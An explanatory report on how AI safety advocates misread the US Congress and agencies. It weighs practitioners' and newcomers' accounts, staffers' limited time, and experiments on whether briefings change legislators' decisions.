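# What AI safety newcomers misjudge in government, according to policy practitioners

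## Who are the AI safety newcomers, and whom do they meet in government?

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, organisations and funders whose main concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. These harms range from the deliberate misuse of a powerful model to AI systems that escape human control. Some members of this community take jobs in government, and others lobby it. They are newcomers there, and practitioners often tell them that they misunderstand how government works. Practitioners are people who have worked in a legislature or an agency, or have lobbied one for a living.

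Practitioners report four misjudgements most often. They say newcomers expect a sound argument to settle decisions that usually depend on other considerations. Newcomers also put too little work into relationships with the staff and officials on whom their access depends. They underrate constituents, the voters in a legislator's own state or district, who decide whether that legislator keeps the job. And they expect bills and agency rules to follow the textbook process, when most bills die early and much of what passes is part of a larger bill.

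In the United States, the two sides had little contact until recently. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between the pseudonymous writers Orpheus and hath, describes how Orpheus began working on policy at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, in March 2023. Orpheus asked other people in AI governance how to approach Congress and found that the vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer. Several encouraged the idea, most found it important but confusing, and one prominent figure advised against it outright. Orpheus held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff that May and June.

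The AI safety community has never had a single programme for government. Orpheus arrived with ideas for licensing advanced AI, drawn from a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency in the Commerce Department. The career guide *The US AI policy landscape* matches policies to particular worries. Someone who fears catastrophic misuse might seek liability rules that make companies pay for serious harm, or insurance schemes that reward firms for better safeguards. Someone who fears an AI takeover might want the law to require safety evaluations before powerful systems are used, or public research money for systems that outsiders can audit. Export controls on advanced chips are another common interest. One example that became law is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish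 their plans for reducing catastrophic risk and protects employees who report problems.

### The routes in

The most direct route into government is to get hired. Congress asks for few formal credentials, and *The US AI policy landscape* estimates that a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years. But congressional staffers almost always have to pick a party and stay with it. Interns spend much of their time answering phones, and even after promotion they will work on AI as one subject among many. Federal agencies offer narrower and more technical work, but applicants may wait months for a reply, and many posts require a security clearance. Few people start in the White House, where most staff bring years of experience from Congress, an agency or a think tank.

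Fellowships shorten the wait. An outside organisation pays the fellow's salary, typically for a year, and helps to place them in a congressional office or an agency. Most congressional fellowship programmes look for an advanced degree or several years of work experience, which suits the many newcomers who come from science and engineering. A fellow does roughly the job of a mid-level policy aide and has to serve the office's agenda, even where it differs from their own goals.

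Other newcomers try to influence government from outside. Think tanks produce analysis and proposals for officials who lack the time to develop their own, and the successful ones also build enough trust with staff to get a paper to the right person at the right time. A new administration also often fills its political posts from think tanks that share its outlook. Think tanks' influence is hard to predict. Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, judged that if the test for think tanks is getting policy implemented, "most would probably fail most of the time."

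Advocacy groups meet legislators' staff to press for particular measures, and they mobilise voters to call their representatives. Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus of the Center for AI Policy had met more than 50 staffers and were drafting a model bill when they were interviewed for *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*. PauseAI, a campaign group, works partly through volunteers who lobby their own members of Congress.

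### Inside a member's office

Each senator and representative has a personal staff, known as the member office, which is smaller than outsiders tend to imagine. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted an average of about 15 staff per House office, with between eight and nine in Washington. The others worked in the member's district, where much of their work is helping residents with federal agencies and representing the member at local events. The Washington staff therefore have to cover every subject Congress might vote on, as well as the press, the diary and the mail. Senate offices are larger, and their staff can specialise a little more.

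The member of Congress casts the votes and decides which bills to sponsor or cosponsor. Below the member, the usual order is chief of staff, legislative director, legislative assistant and legislative correspondent, with interns and fellows at the bottom. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025) gives a fair idea of each job because it draws on 1,377 job advertisements that members' offices placed over about a decade.

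The chief of staff is the member's most senior adviser, and runs the office, helps set its priorities and advises on policy decisions. Members who advertise the post look for strong political instincts. The legislative director leads the policy team. In the House, the job includes briefing the member on all policy matters and pushing the member's proposals in committee and on the floor. In the Senate, a legislative director may manage 12 to 18 people and oversee recommendations on how the senator should vote.

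Legislative assistants do most of the work that a newcomer will see. They draft bills and amendments, write memos and speeches, answer constituents' letters and meet advocacy groups, and one assistant may cover up to nine issues. The legislative correspondent, usually in an entry-level job, handles most of the constituent mail. Pay is a rough guide to seniority. The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* lists median pay in House member offices as $66,866 for a legislative correspondent, $78,605 for a legislative assistant and $120,715 for a legislative director, in 2025 dollars.

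Orpheus met mostly legislative assistants and correspondents, a few legislative directors, and two members of Congress. That is probably typical for a visitor without connections. A legislative assistant can rarely commit the office to anything, but can drop a proposal or write a memo about it for the legislative director, the chief of staff and the member, who may then hear the newcomer's case only in the assistant's words.

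Members run their offices as they please, so staff roles vary. One acquaintance told Orpheus that each office is its own start-up. In some, an intern or fellow whom the member trusts on a technical subject has more say than their title suggests. The Congressional Research Service likewise warns that job titles and duties don't match consistently across offices. Visitors therefore have to find out whose opinion counts in each office.

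### Committee staff, leadership staff, officials and lobbyists

A member office can introduce a bill but usually cannot advance it. The committee with authority over the bill's subject, called the committee of jurisdiction, normally decides whether to consider the bill, amend it and send it on. The chair hires the committee's majority staff, and the senior minority member hires its minority staff. Committee staff tend to be more experienced than member office staff, and they cover fewer subjects and do not answer constituent mail. They also write much of the detail of legislation.

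Petersen counted 1,170 House committee staff in 2023, 38% fewer than in 1977, compared with 6,680 staff in member offices. So the people newcomers can most easily meet are often not those with the most control over a bill. *The US AI policy landscape* gives job-seekers a rule of thumb that is equally useful to lobbyists: other things equal, Senate offices matter more than House offices, committees more than member offices, and the majority more than the minority.

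Finding the right committee is harder for AI because it has no committee of its own. A bill on technical standards may go to the House Science Committee or to Senate Commerce. Military uses fall to the two Armed Services committees. Export controls go to Foreign Affairs in the House and Banking in the Senate. An enthusiastic member who sits on none of the relevant committees can still help, but has much less leverage.

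Leadership staff work for the Speaker of the House, the majority and minority leaders, and the whips, who persuade members to vote with their party. The House had fewer than 200 leadership staff in 2023. The majority's leaders largely control which bills reach the floor, so a proposal with majority support can still wait months or years if it does not fit their plans. Newcomers seldom meet leadership staff early on.

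Congress writes laws and sets budgets, while executive branch agencies carry out the laws, interpret them and write the detailed rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, specifies which chips American firms may sell abroad and to whom. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the government's testing of advanced models. Most people in such agencies are career civil servants, who are formally nonpartisan and stay when the presidency changes hands. They may know a subject thoroughly but have no authority to change course. Political appointees, who number roughly 4,000 across the executive branch, rank above them. An administration chooses appointees to advance its priorities, and they generally leave with it. Appointees may have the authority to change course, but only for a few years and within the president's agenda. The White House staff, about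 2,000 people, steer the agencies and depend on them to carry out policy.

Lobbyists hold no public office. Companies, trade associations, unions and advocacy groups pay them to argue their case, and they compete with newcomers for meetings with the same staffers. Many have worked in Congress themselves. Staff often find them useful because a good lobbyist knows the procedure and which offices are undecided, and may bring draft text. A newcomer who visits an office on an organisation's behalf to win support for a bill is doing the same work, whatever their job title.

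### Asks and champions

An "ask" is the specific action that an advocate requests of an office, which might be to cosponsor a bill, sign a letter to an agency or put a question at a hearing. PauseAI's *US lobby guide* advises readers to make an ask even when they have no bill to support, such as asking the member to make AI safety a priority and talk to colleagues about it. That is a weak ask, because it is hard to check whether the member has done it. Staff often want something much firmer. When Orpheus described a licensing regime, many of them wanted to see the draft legislation. There was none, and Orpheus later counted this among the things to do differently.

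Suppose a newcomer from an advocacy group has 30 minutes with the legislative assistant who handles technology for a congresswoman. The newcomer spends the first five minutes explaining what the group does and hands over a one-page summary. They spend the next ten discussing the risk and the staffer's own questions, which may well be about deepfakes or how to regulate AI without losing to China. (Staff put both questions to Orpheus.) The newcomer then asks whether the congresswoman would cosponsor a colleague's bill requiring AI developers to report serious safety incidents. The staffer cannot say yes, but offers to raise it with the legislative director. The newcomer uses the last ten minutes, as PauseAI recommends, to ask about the congresswoman's priorities this session and what the staffer has seen other offices do on AI. The next day, the newcomer sends a short email with the bill's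 number and an offer to answer questions.

If the congresswoman agrees, the bill gains a cosponsor, which takes little of her time or political credit. It is much harder to find a champion, a legislator who devotes both to getting a particular proposal passed. A champion has staff rework the text, recruits supporters from the other party and keeps asking the committee chair to schedule it. Many of the staff in the meetings that Orpheus and hath describe seemed worried about extinction from AI but had no plan to work on it. In about one office in ten, the staffer reported that the member was very interested and was considering a bill, or a central part in someone else's. Orpheus estimated that about four staffers both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to move legislation. These are one visitor's estimates, and they come from offices that chose to answer an email about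 AI in months when curiosity about it was unusually high. The share across Congress as a whole was probably lower.

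## Who has given these accounts, and how far can they be trusted?

Most accounts of newcomers misreading government come from newcomers themselves. People who worked in Congress or the agencies before the AI safety community took an interest in those institutions have said very little about it on the record. The rest is general advice about Congress, written for scientists or job-seekers, which newcomers have applied to their own case. Keeping these sources separate is useful because advice tends to sound more authoritative each time someone repeats it.

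### Insiders describing newcomers

No committee counsel or veteran lobbyist who has dealt with dozens of safety advocates appears to have published, under their own name, an account of what those advocates got wrong. Such an account would be the best evidence. The available evidence is a handful of remarks, most of which are about something else.

Alex McCoy, Head of Left Coalition at the political advocacy group Humans First, probably comes closest. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he accused the AI safety community of "anti-politics". He argued that legislation on AI is coming in some form and that its content will depend on which organised groups turn up. But McCoy's job is to build the sort of coalition he says the community needs. He was also talking about the community's reluctance to join mass politics, not about anyone's conduct in a congressional office.

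The same article repeats a former Biden administration official's remark to Politico that on the left in Washington, "they think EAs are the devil." EAs are effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good by quantitative reasoning and that supplied much of the early money and talent for AI safety. The official is anonymous and was summarizing what other unnamed people think. Readers can't tell how much contact the official had with effective altruists.

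Two members of Congress have given accounts under their own names. In the news article *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, Representative Jay Obernolte, then chair of the House AI Task Force, called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" and said that colleagues had become more realistic about the technology's dangers. Representative Ted Lieu wanted to know what threat or harm lawmakers would be trying to stop. These remarks are decent evidence of how two legislators judged a policy, but much weaker evidence that its advocates misunderstood Congress, since an advocate can understand Congress and still lose. Obernolte's comments also followed months of conversations with IBM and its allies, who were lobbying on the other side.

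Some press criticism is about AI executives rather than newcomers. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) discusses leaders such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose sweeping policy proposals may fail in a Congress that often gets stuck on technology. Their companies have money and lobbyists that a newcomer from a small nonprofit lacks.

One project interviewed ten current and former congressional staff. This is a better method than gathering stray quotations because it doesn't depend on which staffers happened to speak to a journalist. However, Congress employs thousands of staff, so ten interviews can show that some staff hold a view but not how common it is.

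The most frustrating gap is the lack of a detailed public account from the experienced government relations team at the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), the advocacy group that wrote its own model AI bill. Its executive director, Green-Lowe, describes a team of three. Brian Waldrip had been legislative director to a Republican congressman, Kate Forscey had advised a Democratic congresswoman on technology, and Mark Reddish had managed government affairs for a trade association of first responders. All three worked alongside newcomers and could have compared them with other advocates they had known. Instead, the detailed public account of CAIP's work comes from Green-Lowe, who had been an effective altruist for 15 years.

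### Newcomers describing themselves

Orpheus's account is the earliest of the detailed ones. It is based on those 50 to 70 meetings in 2023, before which Orpheus had done little policy work beyond writing for a student political magazine and joining a university politics institute. The Center for AI Safety approved the trip but had not asked for it. Orpheus had no organisation to rescue or campaign to promote, so this is the least self-interested of the main accounts. However, it is a friendly conversation in which hath asks useful questions but never challenges an answer.

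The British evidence comes mainly from *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* by Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI systems. She briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She also held eight meetings with staff alone. By early 2026 she had given more than 140 briefings.

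García Martínez usually spoke to legislators themselves, because British MPs typically have three to five staff and some peers have none. Orpheus met only two members of Congress on the whole trip. Her account is therefore better evidence of how politicians react to a briefing, but it offers little evidence of how a proposal fares when a junior aide has to pass it up through an American office. She first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI and later wrote to others cold, but in both cases she learned mostly from the people who agreed to see her.

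Green-Lowe's account draws on by far the most American meetings. He counted 406 congressional meetings by CAIP in under two years, and the group tried to meet most of the staff who handle AI policy for 30 minutes about once a quarter. He came to the job from product safety litigation, regulatory compliance and data science. CAIP's founding team in June 2023 was four volunteers with no political experience. His account is valuable because it covers repeated visits to the same offices, whereas Orpheus mostly saw first meetings.

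Transformer describes a different kind of self-criticism, a survey in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named the community's mistakes. Their main complaints were "overly theoretical argumentation" and insularity. Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thought the community had put too much into fundraising and back-room deals and too little into its public image. AI safety experts are well placed to describe their colleagues' habits, but they have no special knowledge of how much harm those habits do in a Senate office.

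These accounts also overlap. The forum lists García Martínez's later post as linking to Orpheus's dialogue, and both give the same warning about polite staff in similar words. Her experience may well have confirmed the warning independently, but it would be a mistake to count the two as separate discoveries.

### General advice applied to newcomers

Serena Booth and Kiri Wagstaff dealt with advocates as Senate staff. Both were computer scientists who came through the fellowship programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, in a group of six recruited for AI in 2023. Booth worked for the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee. Wagstaff advised Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, analysing AI bills, developing new ones and meeting constituents, companies and agencies. She interviewed on 15 August and flew to Washington on 30 August, so she was also new to government,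 though she came from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory rather than AI safety.

Neither Booth nor Wagstaff describes safety newcomers. In *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, Booth summarises a talk to AI researchers about existing law and the agencies that enforce it. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) tells scientists to write a one-page policy brief and, ideally, deliver it in person. One of the six fellows, Eoghan Stafford, came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation with close ties to the AI safety community. Wagstaff's slides list Stafford's background but don't describe how his fellowship went.

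The two women's advice differs on how much the United States regulates AI. Wagstaff told her audience that the country has almost no federal AI regulation so far. Booth calls it a common misconception that AI is not regulated in any meaningful way, and points to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which requires lenders to explain why they refused credit, whether or not they used AI to decide. Wagstaff seems to have meant laws written for AI, while Booth was counting general laws that apply to it. Both statements are defensible, but newcomers would get rather different impressions of US regulation depending on which one they heard.

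Career guides belong with this general advice. One two-part guide for effective altruists considering jobs in Congress draws on its anonymous author's several years of policy work in Washington and conversations with more than two dozen people with extensive congressional experience. That is a respectable basis for explaining how offices work and whom they hire. *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)* advises readers who want Congress to act to get their idea into a big spending bill or an obscure bipartisan one. This advice may be excellent, but its inclusion in a guide doesn't show that AI safety newcomers are unusually ignorant of it. Guides have to explain the basics to everyone, and lawyers or biologists arriving in Washington might need the same explanation.

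Newcomers now pass this advice on to each other. In a 2026 essay for early-career readers, a college student writes that technical people place too much faith in good ideas, and that trust and coalitions count for more with lawmakers. The student admits to not being an expert despite having talked to some staffers. The essay adds very little evidence that the advice is right, and it should not be counted as another practitioner's view that arguments are overrated.

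### What the witnesses stand to gain

Green-Lowe has the most obvious conflict of interest. He wrote his account while CAIP was running out of money, and he told readers it would have to close unless it found more within 30 days. His summary of the series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, describes the opening post as partly a fundraiser. In the later posts, he argues that the AI safety community has too many researchers and too few advocates, and that its funders don't see the problem because most of their staff are academic researchers. He may be right, but as the head of an advocacy group that needed money, he had reason to argue this either way.

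An account is easier to trust when it includes admissions that go against the speaker's interest. Green-Lowe's remark about the inexperienced founding team seems to do so, but he makes it while asking readers to judge CAIP's achievements in light of its small and changing staff, so it also helps his case. Orpheus's admissions are more convincing because they would not help win a donor or a client. Orpheus arrived without a draft bill, helped to write a submission of more than 20 pages that should have been much shorter, and brought a one-page summary only halfway through the trip.

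Lobbyists benefit when people believe that access matters, because access is a large part of what they sell. A lobbyist who tells newcomers that relationships decide everything may be giving honest advice, but that advice also promotes the lobbyist's services. Established safety groups in Washington have a similar but weaker incentive to discourage newcomers, because if newcomers stay away, these groups remain the community's interpreters of government. Orpheus thought it reasonable to fear that clumsy newcomers would damage existing work, but found the prevailing culture "overly protectionistic" towards new efforts.

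Claims about relationships are also hard to check. Orpheus pointed out that some of the relevant information is secret, and that good relations with important people may or may not lead to anything. A friendship with a staffer might matter a great deal in a crisis, but the crisis may never come. Orpheus also thought many people overestimated how much was happening in private, at least in Congress.

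Hindsight creates a different problem. Green-Lowe suggests that alarm in Congress gave the AI safety movement a chance to act in spring 2023, and that the movement wasted it because it had neither a concrete policy nor a network of advocates to support one. Yet he says several later bills that CAIP had helped edit failed because almost nothing passed in the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025 and so included that spring. If that Congress was too unproductive to pass those bills, a better-prepared movement might also have failed in 2023. The two explanations could both be true, since panic can push a slow legislature to act, but there is no way to test whether having a draft bill ready in 2023 would have changed the outcome.

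Accurate advice can go out of date, so a practitioner who says that newcomers are making a mistake may be describing newcomers of two years ago. In a later review of the dialogue, Orpheus wrote that it was no longer so useful to tell policymakers that AI is a big deal for national security, because they now knew, and that advocates needed clear explanations of particular dangers and specific proposals, such as legislative text or a memo to a named agency.

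Anonymity weakens several of the strongest claims. Green-Lowe says that three congressional offices, all of relatively senior members, accepted CAIP's edits to their bills, but that naming them would seriously breach Washington norms. That reason is plausible, but without the names outsiders cannot find the edits, compare the drafts or ask the offices whether they would have made the changes anyway. Anonymous criticism is easier to assess when it concerns a public text. One pseudonymous forum commenter complained that a newcomer's write-up about Congress never mentioned committees or their chairs, which any reader could check by searching the write-up.

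### Politeness, and what to count instead

Staff are supposed to be kind to visitors, and Orpheus warned that they will not tell someone that the meeting wasted their time or left them with a worse impression of AI safety. García Martínez found British parliamentarians and their aides just as unwilling to say so. According to Green-Lowe, even an unwelcome group can often get a meeting or two with a junior legislative correspondent, because it is easier to humour the group than to offend it by refusing. By that reasoning, CAIP's 406 meetings show how hard its staff worked, but not how many offices they persuaded.

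Smaller claims need the same caution. García Martínez advises advocates to follow up relentlessly, and reports that nobody has been angry with her for it and some have thanked her. But she also says these people avoid confrontation, so their politeness doesn't show whether they welcomed repeated emails. Staff can be more blunt about AI than about the advocates who come to discuss it. One told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

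Both advocates therefore look at what people do after the meeting. Orpheus gave most weight to staffers who made introductions, kept sending questions, shared work their office was drafting or wanted to collaborate on proposals. These were a minority of cases, but Orpheus thought most of the trip's value came from them. García Martínez also looks for introductions, as well as offers to sponsor an event in Parliament and public support for ControlAI's campaign. About one in three of the lawmakers she met publicly supported the campaign.

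These actions are better evidence than praise because people risk something by taking them. A staffer who shares an unfinished bill risks a leak, and a politician who signs a public statement may have to defend it to voters and journalists. An introduction is less reliable evidence because, although it can use up a little of a colleague's goodwill toward the staffer, it can also be a polite way to pass a visitor along.

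Some of CAIP's evidence meets this standard. Green-Lowe reports repeated meetings with legislative directors and committee counsels, who also sought the group's advice unprompted. Three offices quoted its endorsements in official press releases, which outsiders can look up. Several invited it to propose AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen. But inviting proposals takes little effort, and an office benefits from quoting an endorsement. This evidence suggests that staff found CAIP useful. It can't show that CAIP changed what Congress did, and the bills it edited did not pass.

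Orpheus wanted groups to be more explicit about their policy goals, wins and losses. Donors could then compare an organisation's claims of influence with its original goals, instead of relying on how warmly staff had received it.

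## Why do good arguments so seldom decide the matter?

Newcomers from technical research are used to seeing good ideas spread without much help. Green-Lowe gives the example of a new technique for making AI systems safer. Its inventors want credit for it, other researchers want to keep up with their field, and AI companies generally want models that follow instructions more reliably. If the technique works and doesn't cost too much, companies will probably adopt it.

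A proposal to regulate those companies has none of these advantages. Green-Lowe argues that it faces two obstacles, and that a better argument removes neither. One is opposition from people who expect to lose from it. The other is inertia, because the people who could act on it have almost no time to consider it. A newcomer who hears nothing back from a congressional office often can't tell which obstacle is the cause, but the remedies are different. A shorter memo and a second meeting may win over a busy staffer, but they will do little if the office agrees with the newcomer and doesn't want a fight with Microsoft.

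### Opposition

Green-Lowe thinks AI executives don't want effective regulation because it would make them share power with officials they don't know or trust. An executive might therefore lose the debate about whether a rule would benefit society and still pay lobbyists to stop it. Green-Lowe also gives the hypothetical example of a House Science Committee chair deciding whether to take on Microsoft. He thinks experts' warnings that some of its products seem dangerous would not be enough. The chair would need a powerful coalition or evidence of very obvious misconduct, such as Microsoft using Windows to steal from its customers' bank accounts.

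Green-Lowe therefore calls winning the debate the first and smallest step. Advocates then have to show that the proposal has allies, such as voters, donors, committee chairs or interest groups outside the technology industry. He has no way to measure how small the step is, and he treats the companies as more united than they may be. A rule that is expensive for one developer may suit a rival that already complies with it. In that case, a good argument can help advocates find out which companies would accept the rule and what changes would satisfy the others.

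### One hour a year

Even a proposal with no opponents has to compete for attention. Green-Lowe supposes that a congressional staffer works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for each. If technology is one of those areas and includes 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours a year. If there are 25 AI proposals, each gets one hour. The staffer also has to deal with the member's latest instructions, breaking news and angry constituents during that hour, so Green-Lowe thinks 20 or 30 minutes is more realistic.

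A staffer who already understands AI might finish reading a proposal in that time and recommend it to the boss. But the typical staffer Green-Lowe describes is a recent political science graduate who has never tried to code. That person may stop halfway through, ask colleagues with similar backgrounds, and agree with them that the proposal sounds like science fiction.

His figures are guesses, but changing them shows where an argument has more room.

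| Staffer | Hours a year | Policy areas | Topics per area | Proposals per topic | Time per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's typical staffer | 3,000 | 6 | 20 | 25 | 1 hour |
| Legislative assistant with nine areas | 3,000 | 9 | 20 | 25 | 40 minutes |
| Committee aide for technology | 3,000 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 6 hours |
| Committee aide for half of technology | 3,000 | 1 | 10 | 25 | 12 hours |
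| Fellow who works only on AI | 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 120 hours |

The last four rows are hypothetical, and nobody in Congress spends every working hour reading proposals, but the differences are still large enough to matter. A detailed case for one way of testing AI models may be little use to a legislative assistant but useful to a committee aide, who has at least six times as long to think about it.

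Green-Lowe's least realistic assumption is that staff divide their time evenly. Suppose his typical staffer instead spends five minutes on each of the 25 AI proposals, about two hours in total, and splits the rest of the 25 hours equally among the three that look most promising. Those three would each get more than seven and a half hours. A newcomer's argument could then matter a good deal, but only if the proposal was one of the three.

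### Why offices first ask who else supports a proposal

Staff can quickly find out whether a proposal has a cosponsor from the other party or an endorsement from a group they know, but working out whether it is a good idea may take days. Even a staffer who cares only about the public good has good reason to start with the quick check.

Suppose an office can work on a bill that would do 100 units of good but has a 1% chance of passing, or on one that would do 10 units of good and has a 30% chance. The expected benefit is 1 unit for the first bill and 3 for the second. Green-Lowe points out that effective altruists reason much the same way when they decide how to spend their own time and money. A newcomer who spends the whole meeting on how much good the first bill would do leaves out its chance of passing, which is what the staffer most needs to know.

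Support also gives the staffer some evidence of a bill's merit. If a careful colleague has already put their name to it, someone has probably checked it for embarrassing mistakes. And a member who backs a bill alone may annoy a powerful company and get nothing in return.

Offices hesitate to support a new proposal that has no supporters yet, and each can wait for the others to act. A champion can break this deadlock by accepting the risk of going first, which is one reason newcomers need champions so badly.

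But offices don't apply the test to everything. Members cosponsor plenty of bills that have little chance of passing, to show voters where they stand. Green-Lowe's account better describes how an office decides where to spend weeks of staff time than how it decides whether to cosponsor a bill.

### Ideas multiplied by advocacy

Green-Lowe says the expected value of the community's policy work is something like Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. If P is close to zero, even excellent ideas achieve almost nothing.

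This is a useful reminder but a poor description of how a bill passes. The formula has no term for the strength of the opposition, although Green-Lowe considers opposition one of the two main obstacles. It also implies that doubling the advocacy doubles the result, but a bill with four-fifths of the votes it needs does not become law. Q and P are not independent either, because it is easier to win support for a well-drafted bill. If a policy would do harm, Q is negative and better advocacy makes things worse.

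Green-Lowe believes the community has far too little P. In 2025 he used the websites of organisations working on US AI governance, and some LinkedIn searches, to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. He classified people mainly by job title and offered the list only to people who gave him a good reason to see it, so outsiders can't easily check his choices. He also left out the ten people at CAIP, who he expected would soon have to find other work. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Some researchers also brief policymakers, but the ratio was still almost three to one after Green-Lowe made a generous allowance for this.

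Green-Lowe concludes that the community should have more advocates than researchers, but his formula doesn't quite support this. Suppose that quality (Q) rises in proportion to the number of researchers, and power (P) in proportion to the number of advocates. With 258 people in total, Q × P is greatest when there are 129 of each, and it is then 48% higher than with his actual figures. On these assumptions, about 73 researchers should become advocates, but no more.

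To justify a majority of advocates, he must also claim that extra researchers add less than extra advocates do. He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site and advocates to carpenters. One surveyor can make a thousand carpenters more productive, but five surveyors can't do much for a single carpenter. He adds that most AI governance research is several steps removed from any particular law. That seems a fair complaint about papers that weigh broad types of policy, but much less fair about research that ends in a draft bill.

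### Whether research has to come first

The usual reply is that advocates should wait until researchers know which policies would help. Green-Lowe cites Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, who saw no consensus in 2021 about how best to respond to AI. Two years later he tentatively favoured some policies. Green-Lowe thinks most of them now warrant more than tentative support.

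His case is good for modest measures. If the law required an outside audit of any model that cost a billion dollars to develop, an unnecessary audit would waste a small fraction of the developer's budget. He also doubts that waiting would make rules easier to write, because he expects the technology to change faster in the future.

His case is weaker for more ambitious proposals, where the details can decide whether a law works. CAIP's own model bill relied partly on how much computation was used to train an AI system. Critics objected that this measure could soon be out of date. Green-Lowe replied that the bill would set up an office to revise the thresholds, and that even a law that lasted only a few years could prevent a disaster. Both answers are reasonable, but someone had to do research to reach them.

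So the dispute is partly about what kind of research the community pays for. The staffers who asked Orpheus for draft legislation wanted more of the practical kind. Lawyers reportedly supplied some in the 2025 fight over a moratorium on state AI laws, when their quick analysis of a compromise helped turn a senator against it. Another general paper on AI governance probably wouldn't have done that.

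### Experiments on briefing legislators

Political scientists have tested how information affects politicians' actions by giving it to a randomly chosen group and comparing what they did with what the others did. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) describes one such experiment in the lower house of a state legislature, where Zelizer worked as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in veterans' affairs.

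Zelizer briefed 76 legislators one-to-one, each on four bills drawn at random from a set of 16 veterans' bills, and gave them a short research report on each. He explained the problem, the cost and the change in the law, but left out the views of interest groups and other politicians. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, Zelizer estimated that a briefing raised the cosponsorship rate by 5.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

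This legislature shows inertia with almost no opposition. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, the house had no veterans committee to inform its members, and only one of the 16 bills drew any votes against it on the floor. In these favourable conditions, a briefing raised cosponsorship by more than 60%, but it changed only about one decision in 20.

Briefings also worked mainly on legislators who already leaned towards the bill. Zelizer looked at how often each legislator had cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. A briefing made little difference to those who rarely had, but it roughly doubled cosponsorship among those with an average record, from 5.1% to 10.7%. If the same is true in Congress, newcomers will get more from briefing sympathetic offices than from trying to persuade hostile ones.

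One bill in the study had a serious drafting error, which the briefings pointed out. Legislators who had heard about the error were 17 points less likely to vote for the bill, even though the sponsor had corrected it by then. This is weak evidence because it comes from one bill that Zelizer picked out afterwards. But it suggests that a specific fault in a bill's text can sway legislators more than a general argument for or against the policy.

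Zelizer worked for a caucus inside the legislature, while most newcomers who lobby come from outside. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested an outside advocate in the same legislature a year later. He was a disabled veteran who had once interned there and still knew many of the members. He and a caucus staffer gave the same information about veterans' bills to different legislators, again chosen at random.

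The advocate met 22 of his 24 legislators but seems to have persuaded almost none of them. His briefings changed cosponsorship by an estimated −1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1, so a gain as large as the five points from the previous year's briefings is unlikely.

Camp and colleagues may be right to conclude that legislators trust information from staff more than the same information from a lobbyist, but this experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. Legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills the staffer was assigned to explain, against 16.3% in the control group. By chance, though, the staffer was assigned two popular bills disproportionately often. When the researchers adjusted for this, his effect fell to 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, which could easily be chance. Zelizer's first experiment is still the best evidence that staff can persuade legislators.

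The other three experiments took place in a northern state with a full-time, well-staffed legislature. In 2016 and again in 2017, a college's lobbyist asked about 200 legislators to tweet their support for two education programmes. He also sent each legislator a one-page research report on one of them, picked at random. In both years legislators were slightly less likely to tweet about the programme in the report, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In 2018 a trade association's president emailed half of another group of 196 legislators about student aid, and nobody in either half tweeted.

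Newcomers can learn less from these results than from the advocate's failed meetings, because emails are easy to ignore and tweets are a crude measure of support. All four experiments also began after the bills or budget items had largely taken shape. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when they can help draft the text or win over a committee's leaders. That would fit the estimate of staff time, since committee aides have longer to listen.

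### When information changes decisions

Information has most clearly affected policy where one person could act on it cheaply. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a convention. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came. When local officials were surveyed 15 to 24 months later, 32% of those in the control group said their municipality was sending such letters. Attending the session made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send them.

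The effect of an invitation was smaller, at roughly four points, because most of the invited mayors stayed away. Even so, a single talk changed policy. The mayors had advantages that a congressional staffer lacks. They could adopt the letters without asking a committee, the letters cost little, and a trusted association of municipalities had organised the session. Some may have acted simply because they heard of the idea, with or without research behind it.

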